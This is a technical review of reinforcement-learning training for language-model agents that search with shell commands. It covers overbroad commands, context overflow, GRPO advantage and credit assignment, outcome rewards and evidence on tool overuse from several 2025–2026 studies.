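# Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model Agents with Shell Access: Overbroad Commands, Excess Context and Unstable Search

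## Shell access, the agent loop and reinforcement learning

A shell is a program that accepts typed commands, runs them and prints the results. A language-model agent with shell access consists of a model that writes these commands and software that runs them and returns the output to the model. Researchers have tried to train these agents to search files and text using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the score for each attempt shapes its later behaviour. Applying this method directly tends to cause problems. *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports commands that match far too much, contexts overfilled with retrieved text, and unstable search behaviour.

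*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the shell as the dominant way for a text-only model to operate a computer, with uses from system administration to scientific computing. But most of the direct evidence on training agents to search with the shell comes from models of 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which researchers trained in 2025 and 2026 to search code repositories or large text collections.

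### The agent loop

The agent in *GrepSeek* answers questions from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, presented as one 14-gigabyte text file with 21 million passages, one per line. The model receives a question and a description of the file, then writes a few sentences of reasoning and one command. Software outside the model runs the command and appends the output to the context, which is the text the model can use for its next step. The model then writes another command or gives its final answer. Each round is called a turn, and a complete attempt, from the question to the answer or the cutoff, is called a rollout or trajectory.

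One of the published rollouts concerns shellite, a naval explosive. The question was which of its components has the formula (ON)CHOH (the Wikipedia text has lost the subscripts). The agent began with this command:

`rg -F "shellite" corpus.jsonl | head -n 8`

The program `rg`, short for ripgrep, prints every line that contains a pattern, and `-F` makes it treat the pattern as literal text. The vertical bar, or pipe, sends the output to `head`, which here keeps only the first eight lines. The agent learned from the output that shellite contains picric acid and dinitrophenol. It then searched for the formula itself, found the passage on picric acid, and answered correctly.

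By default, nothing leaves the model's context. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) formally defines the model's action at step t as a choice based on all earlier outputs and actions, plus the newest output. The output of a careless command in the first turn therefore stays in the context through the last turn, taking up limited space. Salemi and colleagues trained with a context window of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) and at most six turns. A rollout that uses all six turns has an average of about 2,700 tokens per turn for reasoning and command output combined, before subtracting the prompt.

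### A shell compared with a search box

Most search agents before this work used a retriever, a search engine that ranks documents from an index built in advance. The agent sends a query and gets back a fixed number of documents, three in the systems Salemi and colleagues used for comparison. The strongest of those agents also tried the shellite question. It sent four queries, two of them specifically about the formula, and got back passages about other chemicals. Its retriever compares numerical representations of meaning, which handle rare strings of symbols badly, and the agent settled on dinitrophenol.

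That example was chosen to show the shell at its best, and the same paper also includes cases where the shell does poorly. An exact match can fail because a name is missing an accent. Matches also appear in file order rather than by relevance, so a useful passage may come after several poor ones and `head` may cut it off.

The shell lets an agent combine commands. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: `grep 'foo' file | grep 'bar'` keeps only lines that contain both words, and `find . | grep 'report' | grep '2024'` picks out files by two parts of their path. The output may be matching lines, file names or a count. A strong model can benefit from this flexibility without further training. Li and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 shell tools in place of its retriever. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard multi-step research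 questions, rose from 69% to 80%, and the cost of the evaluation fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

For training, though, I would single out the size of the result as the difference that counts most.

 

A search box set to return three documents returns only three, however bad the query is. A shell command has no such limit. Searching the Wikipedia file for the word "the" would print a large part of its 14 gigabytes. The agent therefore has to choose how broad each search should be. *Dr-DCI* (2026) notes that broad searches over a full collection return too many irrelevant matches, while narrow ones can miss the evidence. Broad commands also take longer because each one scans the whole collection, as Zhuang, Ni and colleagues point out in *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026).

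### Code localization and direct corpus interaction

Most of the evidence comes from two search tasks. One is code localization, which means finding the files, classes or functions that must change to resolve an issue, such as a bug report. *CODESCOUT* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the text of a GitHub issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The agent explores the repository with a terminal and submits a list of locations through a separate tool. The correct list comes from the patch that resolved the issue.

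Earlier localization agents mostly had purpose-built tools. LocAgent, for instance, navigates a graph of the code's internal dependencies, and RepoNavigator has a single tool that jumps to the definition of a Python symbol. A plain terminal is appealing largely because `rg` works on any text, whereas the purpose-built tools depend on analysing a particular programming language.

Localization is worth training separately because search takes up so much of a coding agent's effort. In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter coding agent used an average of 23 rounds and 631,000 tokens per resolved issue, with calls to search and view files making up most of the total. They also point out that patches are an incomplete answer key, because a developer may need to read a file without changing it. They therefore went through 67,074 recorded agent runs and added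 files that an agent had opened and then seriously reasoned about.

Li and colleagues use the term "direct corpus interaction" for searching a raw text collection with general-purpose terminal tools, without a retriever or a prebuilt index. The *GrepSeek* agent works this way. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) describes an agent that combines this approach with retrieval. Retrieval tools first gather relevant documents into a local workspace, which the agent then searches using one tool that runs a shell command and another that reads a chosen span of a document.

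A localization agent returns the places it found, while an agent answering questions from a corpus returns a short answer, often just a name or a date, and uses the text it retrieves only to reach that answer.

### How open the shell is

Published "shell" agents differ considerably in what they may run, so "unrestricted" is a matter of degree. The prompt in *GrepSeek* lists 14 programs for finding, printing and rearranging text. The model may join them with pipes, but it may not redirect output into a file, chain separate commands together, or insert one command's output into the text of another. Sutawika and colleagues provide something closer to an ordinary terminal, in a session that persists between commands. They don't use a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits damage) because, they argue, localization never requires running the repository's code.

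Some search agents have no shell. *CodeGrep* offers three read-only functions, for searching text, matching file names and reading files. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, also restrict their models to a small set of search tools, partly for safety and partly so that the product works on Windows. These systems are relevant here because their models must also choose how broadly to search.

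With the least restricted shell access, an agent may modify files, install software and run tests. *T1* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a 122-billion-parameter model on such terminal tasks, and stresses that actions in a terminal can have irreversible side effects. *Tmax* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to terminal tasks, using models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Both papers cover terminal work in general, so they are only indirectly relevant to search.

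### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of returned items that are correct. Recall is the share of correct items that the agent returned. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

Suppose an issue requires changes to two files. An agent that returns four files, including both correct ones, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. An agent that returns a single correct file has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Each gets an F1 of 0.67. Anyone who minds the two errors differently needs F-beta:

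F-beta = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

A β below 1 gives precision more weight. With β = 0.5, the agent that returned four files scores 0.56 and the agent that returned one scores 0.83. Pan et al. and Chen et al. both chose 0.5, for much the same reason. Their search agents pass results to a separate coding agent. An irrelevant file clutters the coding agent's context, but the coding agent can usually find a missing file with a few searches of its own.

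F1 is computed over different items depending on the task. Sutawika and colleagues compute it separately for files, modules and functions and add the three scores. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) uses a combined score for Python, where labels for classes and functions exist, and file-level F1 alone for other languages. *GrepSeek* computes F1 over the words of the final answer. If the correct answer is "Rockstar San Diego" and an agent replies "Rockstar Games", one of the reply's two words is correct and it contains one of the three required words, so its F1 is 0.4.

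### From rewards to updates

There are two common ways to train a model on such tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example rollouts, and is called a cold start when it comes before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs no example rollouts, only a way to score the model's own. The usual score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. *GrepSeek* uses a similar reward, the F1 score of the answer, but gives zero if the rollout breaks the required format.

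Many of these projects turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for language models, traces GRPO to the *DeepSeekMath* paper and explains its main economy. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for the same task and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout i is

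A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

where R_i is its reward, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Salemi and colleagues sample five rollouts per question. If two answer correctly and three fail, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each success then has an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49, or about +1.22, and each failure has an advantage of −0.4 / 0.49, or about −0.82. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question through this term.

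The exact figures depend on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The figures above use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size gives about +1.10 and −0.73. Sutawika and colleagues, who use a related algorithm, do not divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.6 and −0.4.

Training then makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model. The calculation includes only text that the model wrote. Chen and colleagues, for example, mask command output, although the model still reads it as context. In basic GRPO, all the model's text in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the shellite rollout had been one of the two successes above, its two commands, reasoning and final answer would each have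 had an advantage of +1.22.

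## What goes wrong when shell search is trained directly

When Salemi and colleagues trained their Wikipedia agent with reinforcement learning alone, the model wrote ineffective commands and retrieved very large parts of the file. The retrieved text lengthened the context, and training became unstable. The runs frequently exhausted both GPU and host memory, even on systems with up to 1,024 GB of RAM. Training eventually collapsed, so the researchers had to use the last checkpoint saved before the collapse for a later comparison.

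Salemi and colleagues describe this problem in only a few sentences and two footnotes. They indicate how common it was only with the words "often" and "frequently", and don't report what share of commands were too broad, how many runs failed or how early the trouble began. They print the agent's prompt, which tells the model to "always cap output" and explains how to do it with `head`. If the failed runs used the same prompt, that instruction was not enough to prevent the problem.

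### How little of the corpus fits in the context

Passages in the Wikipedia file average about 685 bytes (14.39 GB divided by 21 million), or roughly 170 tokens at a typical four bytes of English per token. A 16,384-token context therefore has room for about 96 passages, and fewer in practice because the prompt and the model's reasoning also take up space.

The output of an uncapped search fits in the context only if the pattern matches no more than about one line in 220,000. In one example question from Salemi and colleagues, the agent has to find the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. It might start with `rg -F "hotel" corpus.jsonl`. If one passage in 500 contains the word "hotel", this command prints 42,000 passages, or about 7 million tokens, which is enough to fill the context more than 400 times.

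The command that the researchers give for the same question is much safer:

`rg -F 'Oberoi family' corpus.jsonl | rg -F 'hotel' | head -n 3`

The command prints at most three passages that mention both the family and a hotel. Three passages take up about 510 tokens, or 3% of the context. `head` enforces this limit however common the search terms are, but the filters determine whether the passages are worth reading.

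The number of lines a pattern will match is unknown until the agent runs the search. The prompt suggests counting first with `wc -l`, which prints the number of matching lines instead of the lines, but counting uses one of the agent's six turns.

By the same arithmetic, even 1,024 GB of RAM might run out. In the published settings, each training step covers 256 questions with five rollouts each, or 1,280 rollouts. If 72 of those rollouts (fewer than 6%) each ran one command that printed nearly the whole file, they would produce more than 1,024 GB of text, which would exhaust the RAM if the software held all the output in memory at once. Salemi and colleagues don't trace the failures to a particular step, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

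An agent can retrieve more text as its performance improves. In the successful run, which began with a cold start, the average number of lines the agent requested with `head` rose from about 5 to about 10 between steps 10 and 200, while the number of commands per rollout fell from 3.06 to 2.56. These figures imply that the agent went from requesting about 15 lines per question to about 27, while its reward improved.

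Oversized output also seems rare when the tools themselves return short results. *TurnCost* (2026) examines SWE-agent, a coding agent with purpose-built tools for viewing files, running tests and listing search results. A typical output is a few hundred tokens, and only extreme cases reach the default limit of 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens, per output. These figures don't carry over to a raw shell, where nothing keeps the typical output short. A single output at that limit would also be one and a half times as long as the Wikipedia agent's entire context.

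### Rollouts that end without an answer

Sutawika and colleagues also saw training collapse, but for a different reason. In early experiments with their localization model, CodeScout-14B, the reward fell to nearly zero late in training. They found that the agent often used up its steps without submitting any locations, so they added a reward for ending on time.

The published version of this agent gets four turns. If it uses all four to search, it scores zero, even when it has seen every correct file.

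Comparing rollouts within a group can make this habit hard to reverse. Sutawika and colleagues sample four rollouts per issue for this model. If only one rollout in ten still submits an answer, about 66% of groups will contain no submission, and the model will get no signal from those groups that submitting would have helped.

This explanation doesn't involve large outputs. But the reward curve would look much the same if the agent had filled its context with irrelevant text, so a collapse in reward isn't enough to identify the cause.

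### Useless exploration and unsubmitted finds

A localization agent can also fail while its training run looks healthy. *A2Agent* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. In one, the agent makes tool calls that don't help it find the relevant code. In the other, a tool call shows the agent the correct code, but the agent leaves it out of its final answer.

In every baseline system the researchers tested, more than 40% of failures came from agents leaving out code they had already seen. In these cases the search had at least partly succeeded, but the agent made a mistake in choosing what to submit. An outcome reward gives little help here, because an agent that saw the right function and omitted it can get the same score as one that never found it.

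These agents had six fixed search tools, including keyword search and a search of past commits, but no shell. A shell agent can fail in the same two ways, but there is no reason to expect the same 40% figure.

Useless exploration is harder to count, because a low number of tool calls is poor evidence of an efficient search. Kim and colleagues compared several systems running on the same 4-billion-parameter model. LocAgent averaged 6.2 tool calls per issue and their own agent 11.7, yet LocAgent took nearly five times as long. Kim and colleagues attribute their agent's speed to more targeted searches, which made its tool outputs about 40% shorter than those of the baselines. Shorter outputs probably can't explain the whole difference, especially since their agent made nearly twice as many calls.

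### Loops, overflow and runaway turns

Reports on general terminal agents give better counts, though their tasks go well beyond search. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models on automatically generated terminal tasks. They then examined the tasks that their best 8-billion-parameter model never solved in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks written by people.

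The model got stuck repeating the same sequence of commands in 30 of these tasks (39%) and ran out of turns in 20 (26%). Both problems occurred in 11 tasks. In about half of the failures, neither occurred, and the model stopped early with a wrong solution.

Gandhi and colleagues also measured command diversity, which is the number of different commands an agent issues after its first error, divided by the total number it issues after that error. Diversity averaged 0.18 in failed attempts with loops, equivalent to nine different commands out of 50, and 0.49 in successful attempts. The model had trained with at most 16 turns but had up to 64 in this test, so some of the looping may come from running it for longer than in training.

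*Terminal-World* (2026) describes similar errors in a 32-billion-parameter terminal agent. In one task, the agent reached its context limit at step 21 and again at step 23. Each time, the system replaced the history with a summary, and the agent lost the details of what it had already tried. In another task, the agent recognised that it was stuck in an interactive prompt but kept sending the same interrupt commands until time ran out.

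*T1* shows that long rollouts can have quite different causes. Its reward counted the tests the agent passed, which gave the agent a reason to keep going. The number of turns grew out of control with a 27-billion-parameter model, but with a 122-billion-parameter model it rose from about 10 to 21 during training and then levelled off. *T1* treats this second increase as useful work because scores rose over the same period.

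When tested, the final 122-billion-parameter model still averaged 94.4 turns, compared with 31.5 before reinforcement learning. On six tasks it failed to solve, it took between 164 and 473 turns before timing out, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, took between 6 and 40. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.6 Sol had a larger context and could reason at greater length.

In another of these training campaigns, the fault was in the software around the model. A mismatch in length settings caused 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history to fail, leaving the agent with only a short fragment of it. The agent repeated work it had already finished, and the average rollout grew from 22 turns to 30, an increase that would look like bad model behaviour to anyone who checked only the turn count.

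Runaway context can also stop training in a system with no shell. *ProActor* (2026) trains an agent to schedule tasks. In one small-scale run, the context grew so quickly that the GPU ran out of memory at around step 12. Another run, with a different reward, failed the same way at around step 16. The memory failures that Salemi and colleagues describe may therefore be partly a general problem of training on long interactions, which broad shell commands make worse.

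### Telling the failures apart in training logs

Common training statistics can hide an overbroad command. *FC-SWE* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, defines "generation length" as the number of tokens the model wrote, excluding tool output. It uses "truncation" to mean that the whole rollout, including tool output, reached its token limit. Two runs can therefore have the same average generation length but very different truncation rates. A command such as `rg -F "hotel" corpus.jsonl` adds about a dozen tokens to generation length, but its output can use up the rollout's entire token limit.

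A third measure, the number of tool-call turns, includes invalid calls. Neither this measure nor the truncation figure shows how many rollouts reached the separate limit of 100 interactions.

The model's own text can also cause trouble. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents try to train other agents. One badly configured attempt produced a model whose reasoning often failed to end. In 74 of 100 coding trials, at least one turn reached the 8,192-token limit without a tool call, compared with 24 for the untrained model. The trained model solved 9 tasks, and the untrained model solved 33. Capping command output would not have shortened the model's reasoning.

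The table lists each failure with its likely signs and a measurement that would help confirm it. Gandhi and colleagues used the measurement for repeated commands, and Kim and colleagues used the one for results found but not submitted. The other measurements follow from how the failures work.

| Failure | Likely signs in the log | Measurement that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Overbroad command | Sudden jump in total tokens or memory use, with little change in generation length | Lines matched and tokens returned by each command |
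| Context overflow | More truncated rollouts, or repeated summaries of the history | Tool-output tokens and model-written tokens, counted separately |
| No submission | Reward near zero, with many rollouts at the turn limit | Share of rollouts that submit an answer |
| Useless exploration | Many turns or long outputs without a better score | Share of turns that reveal a correct location for the first time |
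| Unsubmitted find | Low recall despite a successful search | Correct locations seen, compared with those submitted |
| Repeated commands | More turns and more timeouts | Different commands divided by all commands after the first error |
| Unending reasoning | Turns that reach the generation limit | Share of those turns without a tool call |

### Failures of the base model and failures of training

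A failure that appears during reinforcement learning may have been present in the starting model. *LiteResearcher* (2026) trains an agent to search the web, and many of the agent's wrong answers came from repeating a query or revisiting a page. The starting model already did this, and reinforcement learning removed most of the repetition. The share of rollouts that overran the context window fell from about 28% to 2%, and the average number of turns fell from about 30 to 24.

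CodeScout-14B looks like the opposite case. Kim and colleagues reprint scores for its starting model, Qwen3-14B, on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. With the same terminal setup and no training, the model had an average file-level F1 of 43%. It must have submitted answers fairly often to score that, so the tendency to run out of steps probably developed during training. The untrained model's weakness was that it listed many wrong files along with the right ones, with 36% precision and 71% recall. After training with the revised reward, precision was 71% and recall 69%.

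Failure to submit can also have little to do with training or ability. Sutawika and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two much larger models from 2025, with the same terminal setup. Their file-level F1 scores were 3.2% and 0.8%, but rose to 78% and 82% with a reminder to submit. A model that scores near zero may therefore still be very good at searching. The smallest model in the project, with 1.7 billion parameters, also scored near zero before training, and the researchers fine-tuned it on successful rollouts before reinforcement learning.

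However, training does often seem to make rollouts longer. With a time limit of 600 seconds, the untrained model in *Singularity-Bench* had no timeouts, while most of the trained versions had between 4 and 22. In *T1*, the same model went from 31.5 turns to 94.4 after reinforcement learning, and the share of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks it solved rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

Salemi and colleagues don't report how often the untrained model wrote overbroad commands, so training may have caused the problem, made it worse or failed to remove it.

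Other projects show that direct reinforcement learning in a shell can work. Gandhi and colleagues trained two models without a cold start. They used an older method with a critic and a context of about 16,000 tokens, close to the Wikipedia agent's. Success on their own test tasks rose from 4.0% to 18.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 10.7% to 53.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Sutawika and colleagues also trained their 4-billion-parameter model directly, and its file-level F1 on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 50% to 69%.

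The closest comparison is *Tmax*, which started from Qwen3.5-9B, the same model that Salemi and colleagues used for their main experiments. Without supervised fine-tuning, it raised the share of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks solved from 20.5% to 29.6%. None of these successes involved searching a 14-gigabyte file, and most solutions to the tasks from Gandhi and colleagues needed only 1,000 to 4,000 characters of interaction. The size of the searchable text was therefore probably part of the problem in the Wikipedia experiments, though nobody has tested this by changing only the size.

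Even so, the *Tmax* runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Larger groups of rollouts helped, as did higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, which reduced small differences between the software that generated rollouts and the software that trained on them. To the researchers' surprise, a more reliable sandbox could also make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000. Faulty infrastructure can therefore destabilize a run even when the agent's commands are reasonable.

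## Why the reward does not discourage broad commands

Even with reliable infrastructure, an agent can have an incentive to search too broadly. In the Wikipedia experiments, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the agent read three passages or sixty. A broad command lowers the reward only indirectly, when the extra text stops the agent from finishing or leads it to a worse answer.

### What the reward measures

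Salemi and colleagues score each rollout as

R = φ × F1

F1 is the score for the words of the final answer, and φ is the format check, which is 1 for a valid rollout and 0 otherwise. A valid rollout follows the required order of reasoning, commands and output, and ends with the closing answer tag.

Neither factor in the reward depends on how much text the agent retrieved. Suppose two agents answer the earlier question about the Oberoi head office, one after reading three passages and the other after reading sixty, or about 10,000 tokens. If both reply "Delhi" in the right format, both score 1.

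The rest of the training objective doesn't penalize broad commands either. GRPO can include a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which would discourage an agent that began with narrow searches from broadening them, but Salemi and colleagues set this penalty to zero. The limit on the size of each update slows shifts toward broader and narrower searches equally.

Even when a command exhausts the machine's memory and stops the run before the next update, the model isn't penalized, because it never learns from that rollout.

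Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give a more general version of the argument. They model a choice between answering from memory and calling a tool first. The call is worthwhile if

ΔP > (λ / R) × ΔC

Here ΔP is the increase in the chance of a correct answer, R is the reward for a correct answer, ΔC is the extra cost of the call, and λ is the weight that the training objective gives to cost. With a pure outcome reward, λ is zero, so any increase in the chance of a correct answer justifies the call, even 0.01 percentage points.

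The same reasoning applies to the fiftieth line of a search result. But extra lines take up context and may distract the model, so ΔP can itself become negative.

### When a broad command pays

In a hypothetical example of where the balance might lie, an agent runs the same search with a limit of 3, 20 or 80 lines, at about 170 tokens per line. A correct answer scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the agent can't guess correctly without the evidence. The expected reward is then the product of the three probabilities in the table, which are all invented.

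| Line limit | Tokens returned | Evidence is in the output | Agent finishes in a valid format | Answer is correct, given both | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 510 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 3,400 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 13,600 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The 20-line search scores best, even though it returns almost seven times as much text as the 3-line search and makes the agent more likely to misread the evidence. The 80-line search finds the evidence most often, but it leaves fewer than 2,800 tokens of a 16,384-token context for the prompt, the reasoning and any further searches.

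The broad search scores higher here because the narrow search misses the evidence half the time. If the narrow search's three lines contained the evidence 90% of the time, it would score 0.79, which is more than the 0.76 that a 20-line search would score even if it never missed.

GRPO's response to these differences depends on which rollouts it happens to sample. In a group of five rollouts with two successes, each success has an advantage of +1.22 and each failure has −0.82. If three rollouts searched broadly and two narrowly, and both successes were broad, the advantages add up to +1.63 for the broad rollouts and −1.63 for the narrow ones, so training favours broad searches. If the three broad rollouts overflow and the two narrow ones succeed, the totals are −2.45 and +2.45, and training favours narrow searches.

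If all five rollouts succeed, training does not correct the broad ones, even though searching narrowly is least risky on easy questions like this.

There is some evidence that too much searching eventually reduces accuracy. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which accuracy improved up to about seven searches and then declined. Tokens used per correct answer rose from 722 to more than 9,000. An outcome reward would discourage searching beyond the peak, but it would not penalize the tokens used to reach it. The test varied the number of searches, so it doesn't show how many lines of shell output are too many.

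### One advantage for the whole rollout

Basic GRPO also has no way to separate a useful command from a wasteful one in the same rollout. Suppose the agent answering the Oberoi question starts with this:

`rg -F "hotel" corpus.jsonl | head -n 40`

The broad command prints 40 mostly irrelevant passages, or about 6,800 tokens. The agent then searches for "Oberoi family", finds the right passage and answers correctly. If the rollout has an advantage of +1.22, training makes both commands more likely.

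*TRACE* (2026) similarly argues that the shared advantage does not show whether a turn found decisive evidence, added redundant context or discarded an answer the agent had already found. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of training for code localization.

Over many rollouts, some of these errors should cancel out. A wasteful command that has no effect on the answer should appear at about the same rate in failed rollouts as in successful ones, so training neither encourages nor discourages it consistently.

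Shared credit can also punish good commands. *TAPO* (2026), which trains search agents that handle images and text, gives an example of two rollouts with identical tool calls and different final answers. GRPO encourages the calls in the successful rollout and discourages the same calls in the failed one.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) measures how these effects add up when a 3-billion-parameter model learns to solve maths problems with a code tool. It uses a version of GRPO that calculates the average reward over turns. For a group containing both correct and incorrect rollouts, the total credit for tool calls is

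C = (Mσ / N) × (m⁺ − m⁻)

M is the number of turns, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards across turns, and N is the number of tokens the model wrote. m⁺ and m⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect rollouts. The total is therefore negative whenever incorrect rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per turn on average than correct ones, even if most rollouts are correct.

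Tool credit was negative in most training batches. Giving longer rollouts more weight made this worse, turning positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of a comparison model without tools.

For a shell agent, the calculation would count only the tokens in the command. An overbroad command can be shorter than a carefully filtered pipeline, so the pipeline could receive more total negative credit in a failed rollout. This is an inference from the formula, and the experiments didn't test it on shell commands.

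There is also a case for giving every turn equal credit. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) examines agents scored by a program that checks only the final state, such as the contents of a database. An agent may need five to eight calls to exchange a customer's order, but in 98% of real rollouts only the final write produced any visible progress. A reward based on visible progress would give no credit to the necessary lookups before that write, while equal credit rewards all of them. The argument is weaker for search, where a correct file or passage can appear in the output well before the final answer.

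### What the training log shows

If broader searches help and carry no direct penalty, reinforcement learning should widen searches that start out narrow. The successful run by Salemi and colleagues is a rough test of this, because the model that wrote the commands for its cold-start examples was told to keep the output to five lines or fewer.

The table gives averages from the training log. The fourth column multiplies the two before it, so it is only approximate.

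| Training step | Commands per rollout | Lines requested per command | Lines requested per rollout | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 4.9 | 15 | 4,251 |
| 50 | 2.59 | 6.9 | 18 | 4,554 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 11.8 | 30 | 5,979 |
| 200 | 2.56 | 10.4 | 27 | 6,409 |

The searches became wider, and the average limit rose above the eight-line maximum recommended in the agent's prompt. But the agent's average score across eight benchmarks also rose, from 0.38 with fine-tuning alone to 0.52 with reinforcement learning added.

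The agent's use of exact matching, chained filters and `head` stayed largely the same during training. It seems to have read further down lists of filtered matches, rather than searching without a filter or a limit. The average rollout used 6,409 tokens, less than 40% of the context window.

Salemi and colleagues attribute the additional tokens to reasoning. Retrieved text may account for some of them, since the researchers elsewhere attribute the agent's long rollouts to both reasoning and raw text from the corpus. Twelve more lines would add about 2,000 tokens, close to the total increase of 2,158. But between steps 100 and 200, the number of requested lines fell while the token count kept rising, which fits the reasoning explanation better. The log also records the limits the agent set, and a search with few matches returns fewer lines than its limit.

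The comparison agents received a fixed three documents per search, so they couldn't widen a search. Their number of queries rose during training and then levelled off. The shell agent ran fewer commands and requested more output from each. Both patterns would be expected if extra evidence improves the reward and extra text is not penalized.

However, the shell agent was also limited to six turns, which is a good reason to get more from each command. None of the runs penalized retrieved text, so the log is not enough to determine whether the lack of a penalty caused the increase.

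A result from the agent trained without a cold start supports the same conclusion. It did worse than the full system on seven of the eight benchmarks but better on BrowseComp-Plus, with 39.9% accuracy against 34.2%. There, agents had up to 16 turns and a context of 131,072 tokens, eight times the usual size. The larger context may explain the result, since excessive retrieval should do less harm when there is more room, but the much smaller collection, about 865,000 passages, could also explain it.

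### Excessive searches and tool calls in other studies

Other studies of outcome rewards mostly count searches or tool calls, and their tools are typically Python interpreters or retrievers that return a few passages. These studies can show whether agents learn to make unnecessary calls, but readers can only infer from them whether agents also learn to write overbroad shell commands.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a standard outcome reward. By step 50, almost every rollout included a search. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising, to about 50%.

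They also compared two agents based on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Search-R1, trained with an outcome reward, searched on 82.8% of the questions it could have answered from memory. An agent fine-tuned on selected rollouts did so on 52.5%. Search-R1 had learned to search almost by default, yet it made fewer searches per question, averaging 1.25 compared with 1.56.

Zeng and colleagues found a larger increase in tool calls. They fine-tuned models on maths problems with a Python tool, then trained them with an outcome reward. On difficult competition problems, the average number of turns with a tool call rose from 2.2 to 6.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

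Some of those calls were probably useful. On one set of competition problems, the model's accuracy rose from 10.4% before any of this training to 40.0% after it. A 32-billion-parameter model made more calls on competition problems after training, but on easier school problems its average number of calls fell from 1.0 to 0.5 while its accuracy rose. An outcome reward can therefore reduce tool use when the model no longer needs the tool.

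The best evidence that the lack of a penalty for tool calls matters comes from Zeng and colleagues' next experiment. They continued training the same models, but subtracted 0.05 from the reward of each correct rollout for every call. Across three sets of maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of turns with a call fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while its accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points. They also increased the group size to 32 rollouts, so the penalty may not explain the whole change.

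Projects that use outcome rewards usually control overuse with a hard limit on the number of calls, according to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026). In a shell, that limit does not restrict the size of each result, and it may encourage the agent to request more with each call.

Other results show agents searching too little. In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with rewards only for a correct answer and the right format. Of the models' searches, 3.8% to 8.4% were for something the model already knew. But when the models relied on memory for a step, they were wrong 33.9% to 57.6% of the time.

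These rates depend heavily on the definition of an unnecessary search. Wu and colleagues gave the model each search query on its own and checked whether it could answer from memory. The earlier *Search Wisely* (2025) also let the model use the preceding context, which should make more searches count as unnecessary. Wu and colleagues cite a rate of over 27% from that paper.

Tang and colleagues instead tested whether the model could answer the whole question from memory, and whether it kept searching after finding enough evidence. The choice of measure can change the results greatly. Wu and colleagues' method for reducing unnecessary searches had a rate of 2.3% on their measure of such searches. When Tang and colleagues tested the same method, it searched on 100% of the questions the model could answer from memory, and 19.5% of its searches were redundant.

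Outcome rewards can also leave both problems in the same agent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model only for answers that exactly matched the reference. In 23.4% of its rollouts, the model skipped searching, repeated a query or made an invalid search. It answered correctly in 20% of these rollouts, compared with 52% of the others. Hard questions may cause both bad searches and wrong answers, so the searches may explain only part of the gap.

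Some overuse of tools predates this kind of training. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested existing models on 750 easy tasks. A 1.7-billion-parameter model made 864 tool calls, and a 70-billion-parameter model made 1,482. Researchers who examine only the finished agent can't tell how much of its overuse came from the latest reward.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) report the highest rate of waste among these studies in *CARE-PO*. They examined 221 rollouts by models of 9 and 27 billion parameters on GAIA, a set of long tasks that require several tools, and judged that 68% of all calls could be deleted or merged without losing evidence needed for the answer. The same caution applies here, because they collected these rollouts before their own training and the link between this waste and outcome rewards is therefore their interpretation.

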